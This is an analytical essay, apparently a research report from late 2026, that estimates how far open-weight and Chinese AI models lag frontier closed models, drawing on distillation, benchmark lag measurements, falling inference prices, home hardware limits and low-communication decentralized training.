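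Rivals can copy an advance quickly. Within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only its general outline had built a competing model, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute.

DeepSeek-R1 is the more important case. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. By those estimates, R1 came close to o1 on those benchmarks despite the tenfold gap in training compute in question here.

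The o1 figure is a guess, though, which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little extra compute. GPT-4o was also seven months older than V3, the model DeepSeek used to build R1. Over seven months, ordinary progress would have cut the compute required by a factor of about two if methods improve 2.8-fold a year, or nearly four at Epoch AI's own best guess of tenfold a year. That leaves a factor of roughly three to five to be explained by DeepSeek's skill, whatever it learned from OpenAI, and errors in the guess. OpenAI had also finished o1 some time before DeepSeek matched it, so the match does not show that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI.

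A follower that copies has to work out what the leader did and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can copy too, most easily from followers that publish their models and methods. Copying has not spared MiniMax or Z.ai most of the cost of experiments.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds from leaderboard scores that developers improve most in the abilities where they lag. But among developers whose previous models were equally good, those facing stronger rivals did not release better models. If developers caught up by copying, those with stronger rivals should have had more to copy and released better models. The results fit better with the explanation that improvement is easier for developers who are behind, although a study of this kind can't establish the cause.

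### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation originally meant training a student model to reproduce the probabilities a stronger teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Developers now use the word more loosely for training on text the teacher generated. The difference matters to outsiders because they can usually buy a closed model's text but not its full probabilities.

DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples and trained several smaller open-weight models on them. Epoch AI describes this as distillation from R1's output probabilities, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports ordinary training on the examples, which makes the case more relevant to developers trying to catch up. The smaller models below are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics. GPQA tests graduate-level science with four-choice questions,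 so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model with 7 billion weights nearly matches its teacher on MATH but scores 22 points lower on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. The smallest distilled model does only a little better than guessing on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA.

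The examples contain about 4 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-weight student on them once takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about one five-thousandth of what R1 took. But Alibaba had already trained that student on about 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for R1. Distillation replaced the expensive reinforcement learning that came after this initial training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, on every benchmark in the comparison, the distilled student beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. A developer who starts from a downloaded Qwen model pays for neither the initial training nor the reinforcement learning, as long as companies like Alibaba keep publishing their weights.

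*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) calls distillation a "powerful democratizing force" that lets startups and universities build competitive reasoning models. That is fair for a fixed level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, credits distillation with most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. Keeping up with the frontier is harder, because the teacher model has to exist before anyone can distill it.

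### How much of the tenfold gap distillation closes

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. One piece of evidence is the open-source model Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models are further evidence. They are distilled from its larger models and probably have several times fewer weights, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse, though, on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

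Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then has the equivalent of about a third. If effective compute grows fourteenfold a year, as assumed earlier, the follower's lag shrinks from ten months to between five and six.

More examples from a stronger model would not necessarily close the remaining gap. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its students, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But a small student model cannot store all the knowledge in a large teacher model. Lambert also argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a lab trying to catch up still has to build the training environments and pay for the training runs. *DeepSeek-R1*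 similarly concludes that further advances may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The leading labs can also keep their best models to themselves or try to block distillation.

The estimate of several-fold is weak, as Epoch AI admits. Olmo 3 needed fewer training tokens and the mini models needed fewer weights, and neither saving converts neatly into compute. A follower can also combine methods, and their savings multiply. If distillation saves fourfold and copying saves another two and a half times, the tenfold gap is gone. Epoch AI mostly asks whether each method could close the gap alone, so it is somewhat more pessimistic about followers than its evidence supports, although savings from copying and distillation probably overlap. But the tenfold figure describes spending in 2025, and the leaders have since committed to far larger data centers. If the gap grows to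 thirtyfold, a follower that saves threefold will still have the equivalent of only a tenth of the leader's compute.

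## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A rough calculation based on compute and distillation suggests that a developer in the position of the Chinese labs should be five to six months behind the leaders. Measured lags for the best open-weight models in 2026 range from six weeks to ten months. Much of that variation comes from what people test and how close a model must come to count as having caught up.

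### Measuring a lag

Epoch AI published its method along with its estimate of May 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability score, *C*. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each benchmark in the index has a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply results rise with capability. In the usual form of such a model, the expected result is

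result = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI fits *C*, *D* and *a* to all the known results at once, so it can compare two models that were given different tests.

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. The average includes the periods between releases, when the best open-weight model stays the same and the lag grows by a day every day.

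Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an estimated score of 151.6. The first closed model to clearly pass that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with an estimated score of 153.5. Comparing the two estimates directly puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind.

But the estimates are uncertain because they depend on which tests each model was run on. To account for this, Epoch AI uses a procedure called bootstrapping. In each of many rounds, it draws results at random from the original set, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and fits the index again. If the open model scores higher than an earlier leader in at least 5% of rounds, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

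Suppose that K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in 20% of rounds and December's GPT-5.2 Pro in 10%, but GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, in only 3%. (These percentages are invented.) The lag on 20 April would then run from 5 February and be about two and a half months instead of five.

Under the 5% criterion, the average lag was four months. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the same data would give a lag of six months. The 5% criterion is easier to meet when scores are noisier, so an open model with few test results can look closer to the frontier than it is.

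Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which doesn't require a rule for handling ties. The gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. That is closer to the six-month estimate of the lag than to the four-month one, so four months is probably the low end.

### The other measurements

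In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. It used an older method, which measured how long open models took to reach each level of ability. The central figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so the later figure of four months is not evidence that the lag has grown.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, fits trends to METR's time horizons in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

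Two studies look at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models itself for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A group of independent analysts compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions outsiders are not supposed to see.

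| Date | Measured by | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter criterion |
| Mid-2026 | Independent analysts | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Mid-2026 | Independent analysts | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
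| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture-assembly images | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

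The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Release-day figures measure open models when their lag is shortest, so they should be lower than a daily average.

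### Tests that developers can train for

The independent analysts set thresholds about five percentage points apart on each of 17 benchmarks. They then measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, and each counts as a gap of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

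The most likely reason open models do worse on private tests is that their developers train them for the public ones, which they can do without cheating by using the actual questions. SemiAnalysis points out that a developer can build reinforcement learning environments that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. Closed labs can do this too, but they also have the needs of many paying business customers to aim for. Epoch AI accepts that open models do worse on private tests and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

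The size of the difference is less certain. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests are private, so part of the longer lag may come from the subject matter. People who run private tests also tend to use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some private tests were not fully private (OpenAI had access to part of one), which would make the closed models look better than they were. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which crossings to include, although the analysts overruled it in several cases.

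Kimi K3 shows the same pattern in a single model. It trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, according to scaling01's report of Epoch AI's preliminary results. On several public coding tests, K3 matched models that were a few weeks old.

### Longer tasks

The scaling models suggested that a small difference in reliability per step becomes a large one over a long task. AISI's tests are useful here because the same team ran the same models on both short and long tasks.

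The short set has 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the long test than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and had never led the field in hacking.

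AISI considers the long test weaker evidence because it includes few such networks. A model may also stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill rather than the ability to sustain a long plan. Still, the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag on time horizons seems to go against it. By Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means that they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. Its fit also gives open models a doubling time of only 3.9 months, which would put them ahead within a year, but nothing else in the table suggests that. Mozilla's conclusion that below eight hours "either model does the job" is too generous, since a model still fails half of the tasks that are as long as its 50% time horizon.

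Open-weight models also trail on long documents. Mozilla cites a test in which models have to find several facts in a million-token text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

### One model, several lags

scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, trailed closed models by about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag was about five months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a provisional score of 155.5.

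Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index by hand, and 58% of the total goes to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, where K3 is strongest. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to hard tests that separate the best models, including mathematics. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the Epoch index as a measure of general ability. That seems fair, so a firm building coding agents might reasonably care more about the shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

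K3 did even better on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot chose to publish results, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 test vision or agent tasks. The set includes little mathematics and no tests of long documents or hacking.

Mozilla's breakdown is more informative. When developers compared websites without knowing which model had built them, K3 came first in six of seven categories. K3 scored 88.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model works through a command line, and 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6 on FrontierSWE, a harder set of software tasks. Fable 5's largest lead over K3 was in professional knowledge work, at 92 Elo points, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons. Most of these figures come from the models' own developers.

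K3.1 Pro followed in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a version of K3 with further post-training and about 3 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each at 53. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that it was within a point of Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to narrow the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

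By early December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from time to time, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. But accurate headlines six weeks apart could have described open models as nearly caught up and as far behind.

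### Closed models that outsiders cannot use

All of these measurements date frontier capabilities from when the public could first use them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for a limited group of security defenders, and the public first got a similar model, Fable 5, on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that the two models score within about a point of each other on the Epoch index. Counting from February instead of June adds three and a half months to the lag of whichever open model first reaches that level.

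That correction can go too far, because open developers also spend time testing a finished model, so only the difference between the two delays counts. SemiAnalysis adds that such delays are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, while Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos probably finished training. The internal date is the right one for judging who has the most capable AI, but the public date is the right one for agent deployers, who can build only on models they can get.

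Mythos also tested whether open models could follow a sudden jump in capability. AISI warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag might not hold, because it covered closed models only up to February. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete, working attacks on software without human help, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos as the first model able to do so. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and their finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos at building such attacks. But the timing is close to Barry's figure of six to seven months, so open models seem to have followed the jump without an unusual delay.

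### A gap that opens and closes

SemiAnalysis argues that a single average hides how the gap repeatedly opens and closes. In its account, a leading lab pulls ahead by finding a new way to improve models. Other labs work out what it did, helped by distillation, and catch up until another new method reopens the gap. To test this, SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and ran a separate set of benchmarks for each, again setting the best result to 100.

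In the first era, models improved mainly through larger pre-training. Llama 2 70B, the first open model near the frontier, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models first closed that gap with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, roughly 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. The second era, that of reasoning models, began with o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and its updated version caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. In the third era, that of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era.

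The description of a cycle is persuasive because it explains why Epoch AI found that the gap had closed completely in mid-2024, when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and why it opened again that September with OpenAI's first reasoning models. It also gives reason not to read much into any single month.

The claim that the gap is halving is much weaker, because it rests on three cases and on the choice of where the third era begins. SemiAnalysis picked Opus 4.5 for its reliability in practice, although GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, scored higher on the same benchmarks. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and a sequence of 17, 8.5 and 6 months looks less like a consistent halving. OpenAI and Anthropic also released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 213 days in the first. When each release is a smaller improvement, open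 models can match any one of them sooner without getting closer to the newest. The analysts who compared public and private tests found instead that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since.

SemiAnalysis doesn't treat its scores as conclusive. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on the firm's combined measure, but the firm's staff prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

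### Looking back and looking ahead

All these lags look backwards, to closed models of the past. People often want to know something else, namely how long open models will take to reach the closed models of today. If both sides advance steadily,

backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ the leader's yearly pace

time to reach today's frontier = gap in points ÷ the follower's yearly pace

If an open-weight model scores 8 points below the leading closed model, and the closed model has been gaining 14 points a year, the closed model was at the open model's present level about seven months ago. The open model will need nearly ten months to reach the closed model's present level if it gains 10 points a year, or about five months if it gains 20. The seven-month lag can be measured now, but the time the open model will need is a forecast.

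For K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, but expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview only 11 months after its announcement (range roughly 9 to 14). K3.1 Pro may already have beaten that forecast. It matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the Epoch index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), compared with scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos. If K3.1 Pro's Epoch score is close to Fable 5.1's, an open model passed Mythos seven months after its announcement. But K3 looked much better on an Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch AI's, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

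Frontier progress has also sped up. In May, the highest score in Epoch AI's data was GPT-5.5 Pro's 159. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI revises all its scores as new results come in, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a gain of about 15 points in under seven months, nearly twice the earlier pace of 14 points a year. A model four months behind would trail by less than 5 points at the earlier pace and by almost 9 at the newer one. Open models could therefore keep the same lag in months while falling further behind in capability.

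### American and Chinese models

Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Up to about the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was longest at the start, as no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024.

Epoch AI notes that this gap closely resembles the one between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Chinese models trail by seven months on average, and open models by three. For part of 2024 the best open model was Meta's Llama, so open models had caught up with the frontier while Chinese ones had not. The comparison of countries also used a stricter rule for ties, requiring a model to come within one point.

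The overlap makes the open–closed lag hard to interpret. The lag reflects how far Chinese labs, with much less compute, are behind American ones at least as much as any effect of publishing weights. It also depends on those labs continuing to publish. Without the Chinese models, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though still well below the strongest closed American ones.

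### Which claims hold up

Good evidence indicates that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best public closed ones on broad tests, usually by three to six months. Epoch AI and Raschka both found gaps in that range, using different indexes and different rules for what counts as a tie. The main exception is K3, which trailed by a month and a half on an index that favours what it does best.

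There is also good evidence that the lag is longer on unfamiliar problems, hacking and long tasks, where most estimates run from six to ten months. Each of these tests has a different weakness, but the results mostly agree. A deployer who wants an agent to work alone for hours should plan on the longer lag.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026, but Barry's later figure is at the top of that range, and the studies of general ability disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Open models have caught up on particular tasks, such as building web pages, and nearly caught up on one general index for a few weeks. None of the 2026 measurements suggests that they are years behind.

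## What a small budget can run and train

Anyone can download a model that trails the frontier by four months, but running it costs money. The cost of doing a given task with AI has fallen extremely fast, but it has become more expensive to use the best model on the hardest work it can do.

### The price of a fixed result

*The Price of Progress* measures how quickly a given benchmark score becomes cheaper. Prices per token would be misleading, because newer models write out far more reasoning before they answer. The MIT researchers behind the study therefore took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged for that model at the time. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

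log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) + *β*₂*t*

where *y* is the score and *t* is the date in years. The price of a fixed score then falls by a factor of *e*^(−*β*₂) each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore it.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
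|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models |

The study's headline figure, that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, is a fair summary for exam questions. Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to what agents do, but its estimate uses 13 price points, and the interval is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all.

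To separate the causes, the researchers assumed that open-weight models sell at close to cost, because anyone can host them. The fall in their prices should then reflect technology alone. Chips of a given performance became 30% cheaper each year, which is a factor of 1.43. Dividing the open-weight figures by 1.43 leaves a little over three for better algorithms, a term that here includes better data and distillation. Prices fell faster across all models than among open ones, and the study puts the difference down to competition. With the figures in the table, this gives

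GPQA: 1.43 (hardware) × 3.22 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

AIME: 1.43 (hardware) × 3.28 (algorithms) × 2.49 (competition) ≈ 11.7

The competition factor is the least reliable because it is the remainder after the other two are accounted for, and it differs greatly between the two tests. Open models' prices do not always follow costs. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla counts as the first increase in an open model's list price.

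Prices also fall much faster for demanding work than for easy work. They fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In Mozilla's longer series, which fits this pattern, the price of the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's ability fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or threefold a year. Most of the price drop for a given level of ability probably comes soon after that level stops being new.

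### Why the bill can rise anyway

Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. That range is rough because it comes from only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. The cost rose because users pay per token, and the newest models get their best results by using many more tokens. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at the highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

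Suppose a firm has two jobs for AI, and each costs $10 today. The first never changes, and its price falls fivefold a year. The second is always the longest task that the newest model can finish. Each year that task needs ten times as many tokens, while the newest model's price per token halves. (These rates are invented, but the resulting fivefold rise is within the measured range.)

| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
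|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task, bill | $10 | $2 | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Longest task, tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Newest model, price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| Longest task, bill | $10 | $50 | $250 | $1,250 |

Year 3's longest task then starts getting cheaper too, and at fivefold a year it reaches $10 in year 6. By then a buyer who can spend only $10 per task is three years behind. If prices of fixed results fall by a factor *f* each year and the frontier bill rises by a factor *r*, that buyer follows the frontier at a speed of

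ln *f* / (ln *f* + ln *r*)

With *f* and *r* both at five, this is half the frontier's speed. The study's own ranges give about a third to two thirds, which is close to the scaling models' results for developers who train on a fixed budget. The calculation leaves out buyers who pay the full price for a few important jobs and use cheap models for everything else.

When the researchers held cost constant, models improved only about half as fast on GPQA, but the difference was small on mathematics and software repair. The researchers warn that if the cost of frontier models keeps rising, the best models, which many consumers can use today, may become available only to people and organizations with large budgets.

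Moonshot lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In September 2026, Mozilla put this at 60% of the price of the leading closed model, which scored three points higher than K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and 30% of the price of Claude Fable 5, which scored two points higher. Those ratios imply prices of about $5 and $25 for the leading model and $10 and $50 for Fable 5. The saving on a finished task also depends on how many tokens each model uses. If K3 used twice as many tokens as Fable 5 for the same job, it would save 40% instead of 70%.

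### Running a model at home

Someone who owns the hardware pays only for electricity to run a model, whatever AI providers charge. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from six to 12 months earlier. In its data, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, had scored 52. By August, GPT-5 had raised the top score to 69.

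The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, and a model runs quickly only if its weights fit in that memory. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, often four, which shrinks a 30-billion-weight model to about 15 gigabytes with a small loss of quality.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read those weights:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

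A 2024 MacBook Pro can read 546 gigabytes per second from memory. To run a conventional model with 70 billion weights, it has to read about 40 gigabytes for every token, so it can produce at most 14 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token, so the laptop has less to read. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion for each token, and the same laptop runs it at 40 to 60 tokens per second.

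*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) shows how much this helped. Apple's most expensive laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model it could run at a usable speed rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The scores are also for the full-precision versions, and the compressed copies that people run at home usually score one to three points lower. The runner-up, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and takes up only 15 gigabytes, so it would fit on the gaming card too.

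Epoch AI has not updated its estimate of the lag for home hardware, and later evidence suggests it may now be too low. In September 2026, the best model that Mozilla listed for a single GPU was 23 points below the top of the index, while the best for a single server was 10 points below. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match the open-weight GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks, so the forecast implies a lag of about 22 months, even though Osman is an enthusiast for home hardware.

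Epoch AI also cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Inkling 2 Mini, a recent release from the American lab Thinking Machines, gives some reason to worry about this. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model has 26 billion weights and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. It produces about 200 tokens per second on two older gaming cards and beats Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, where it read the code but never edited a file.

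The best open-weight models are too large for home machines. Kimi K3, at 1.7 terabytes, needs the memory of 53 RTX 5090 cards or three servers with eight H100 chips each. Enthusiasts have found ways to run very large models with less hardware. *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (Local Model Watch, 2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran a model of 748 billion weights with a single gaming card and a large amount of ordinary memory. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on software that needs only 25 gigabytes of memory to run a 1.5-terabyte model, so nearly all the weights must stay on disk.

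The speed formula shows why that is slow. K3 uses an estimated 50 billion weights per token, or about 30 gigabytes. A solid-state drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second would need more than four seconds for each token, and over an hour for an answer of 1,000 tokens. That might be fast enough for a job left overnight, but an agent that writes millions of tokens would take months.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

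If small groups could pool their hardware to train models, they would depend less on companies like Moonshot continuing to publish theirs. Slow communication between machines makes this difficult. Developers usually split a training run by giving each chip a copy of the model and different text to learn from. After every step, the chips have to exchange gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for every weight. In a worked example from EXO Labs, a job that takes one GPU 1,000 minutes takes two GPUs 505 minutes in the same data center, but 10,500 minutes over the internet.

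Larger models would take far longer to train over home internet connections. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days per training step at that speed. A full training run has about 235,000 steps, so it would last about 5,000 years.

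Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"). Each participant starts from the same weights *θ* and trains alone for *H* steps, reaching its own weights *θᵣ*. It then sends the others only the total change,

Δ*ᵣ* = *θ* − *θᵣ*

and everybody updates the shared model using the average change:

new *θ* = *θ* − *α* × average(Δ*ᵣ*)

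If *α* is 1, the new model is the average of all the participants' models. The cycle then repeats. DiLoCo worked with only a small loss of quality when *H* was as high as 500, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source version, found that participants could send the changes in 16 bits per weight instead of 32 without noticeable harm. Later methods use as few as four bits, which would cut the ten years to about 15 months.

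*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run so far, which compressed the changes much further. Participants divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is 146 times less. Each participant sent about 2 gigabytes per round instead of 288, and rounds took place only once every 30 steps. Participants added the changes they had left out to the next round's changes, so small adjustments accumulated until they were large enough to send.

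Anyone with suitable hardware could join this run without permission, so some participants might cheat to collect the cryptocurrency it paid. The organizers' software tested whether each contribution reduced the model's loss. It gave participants a negative score if their changes helped more on random text than on their assigned text, because that suggested they had copied someone else's work.

### The largest runs

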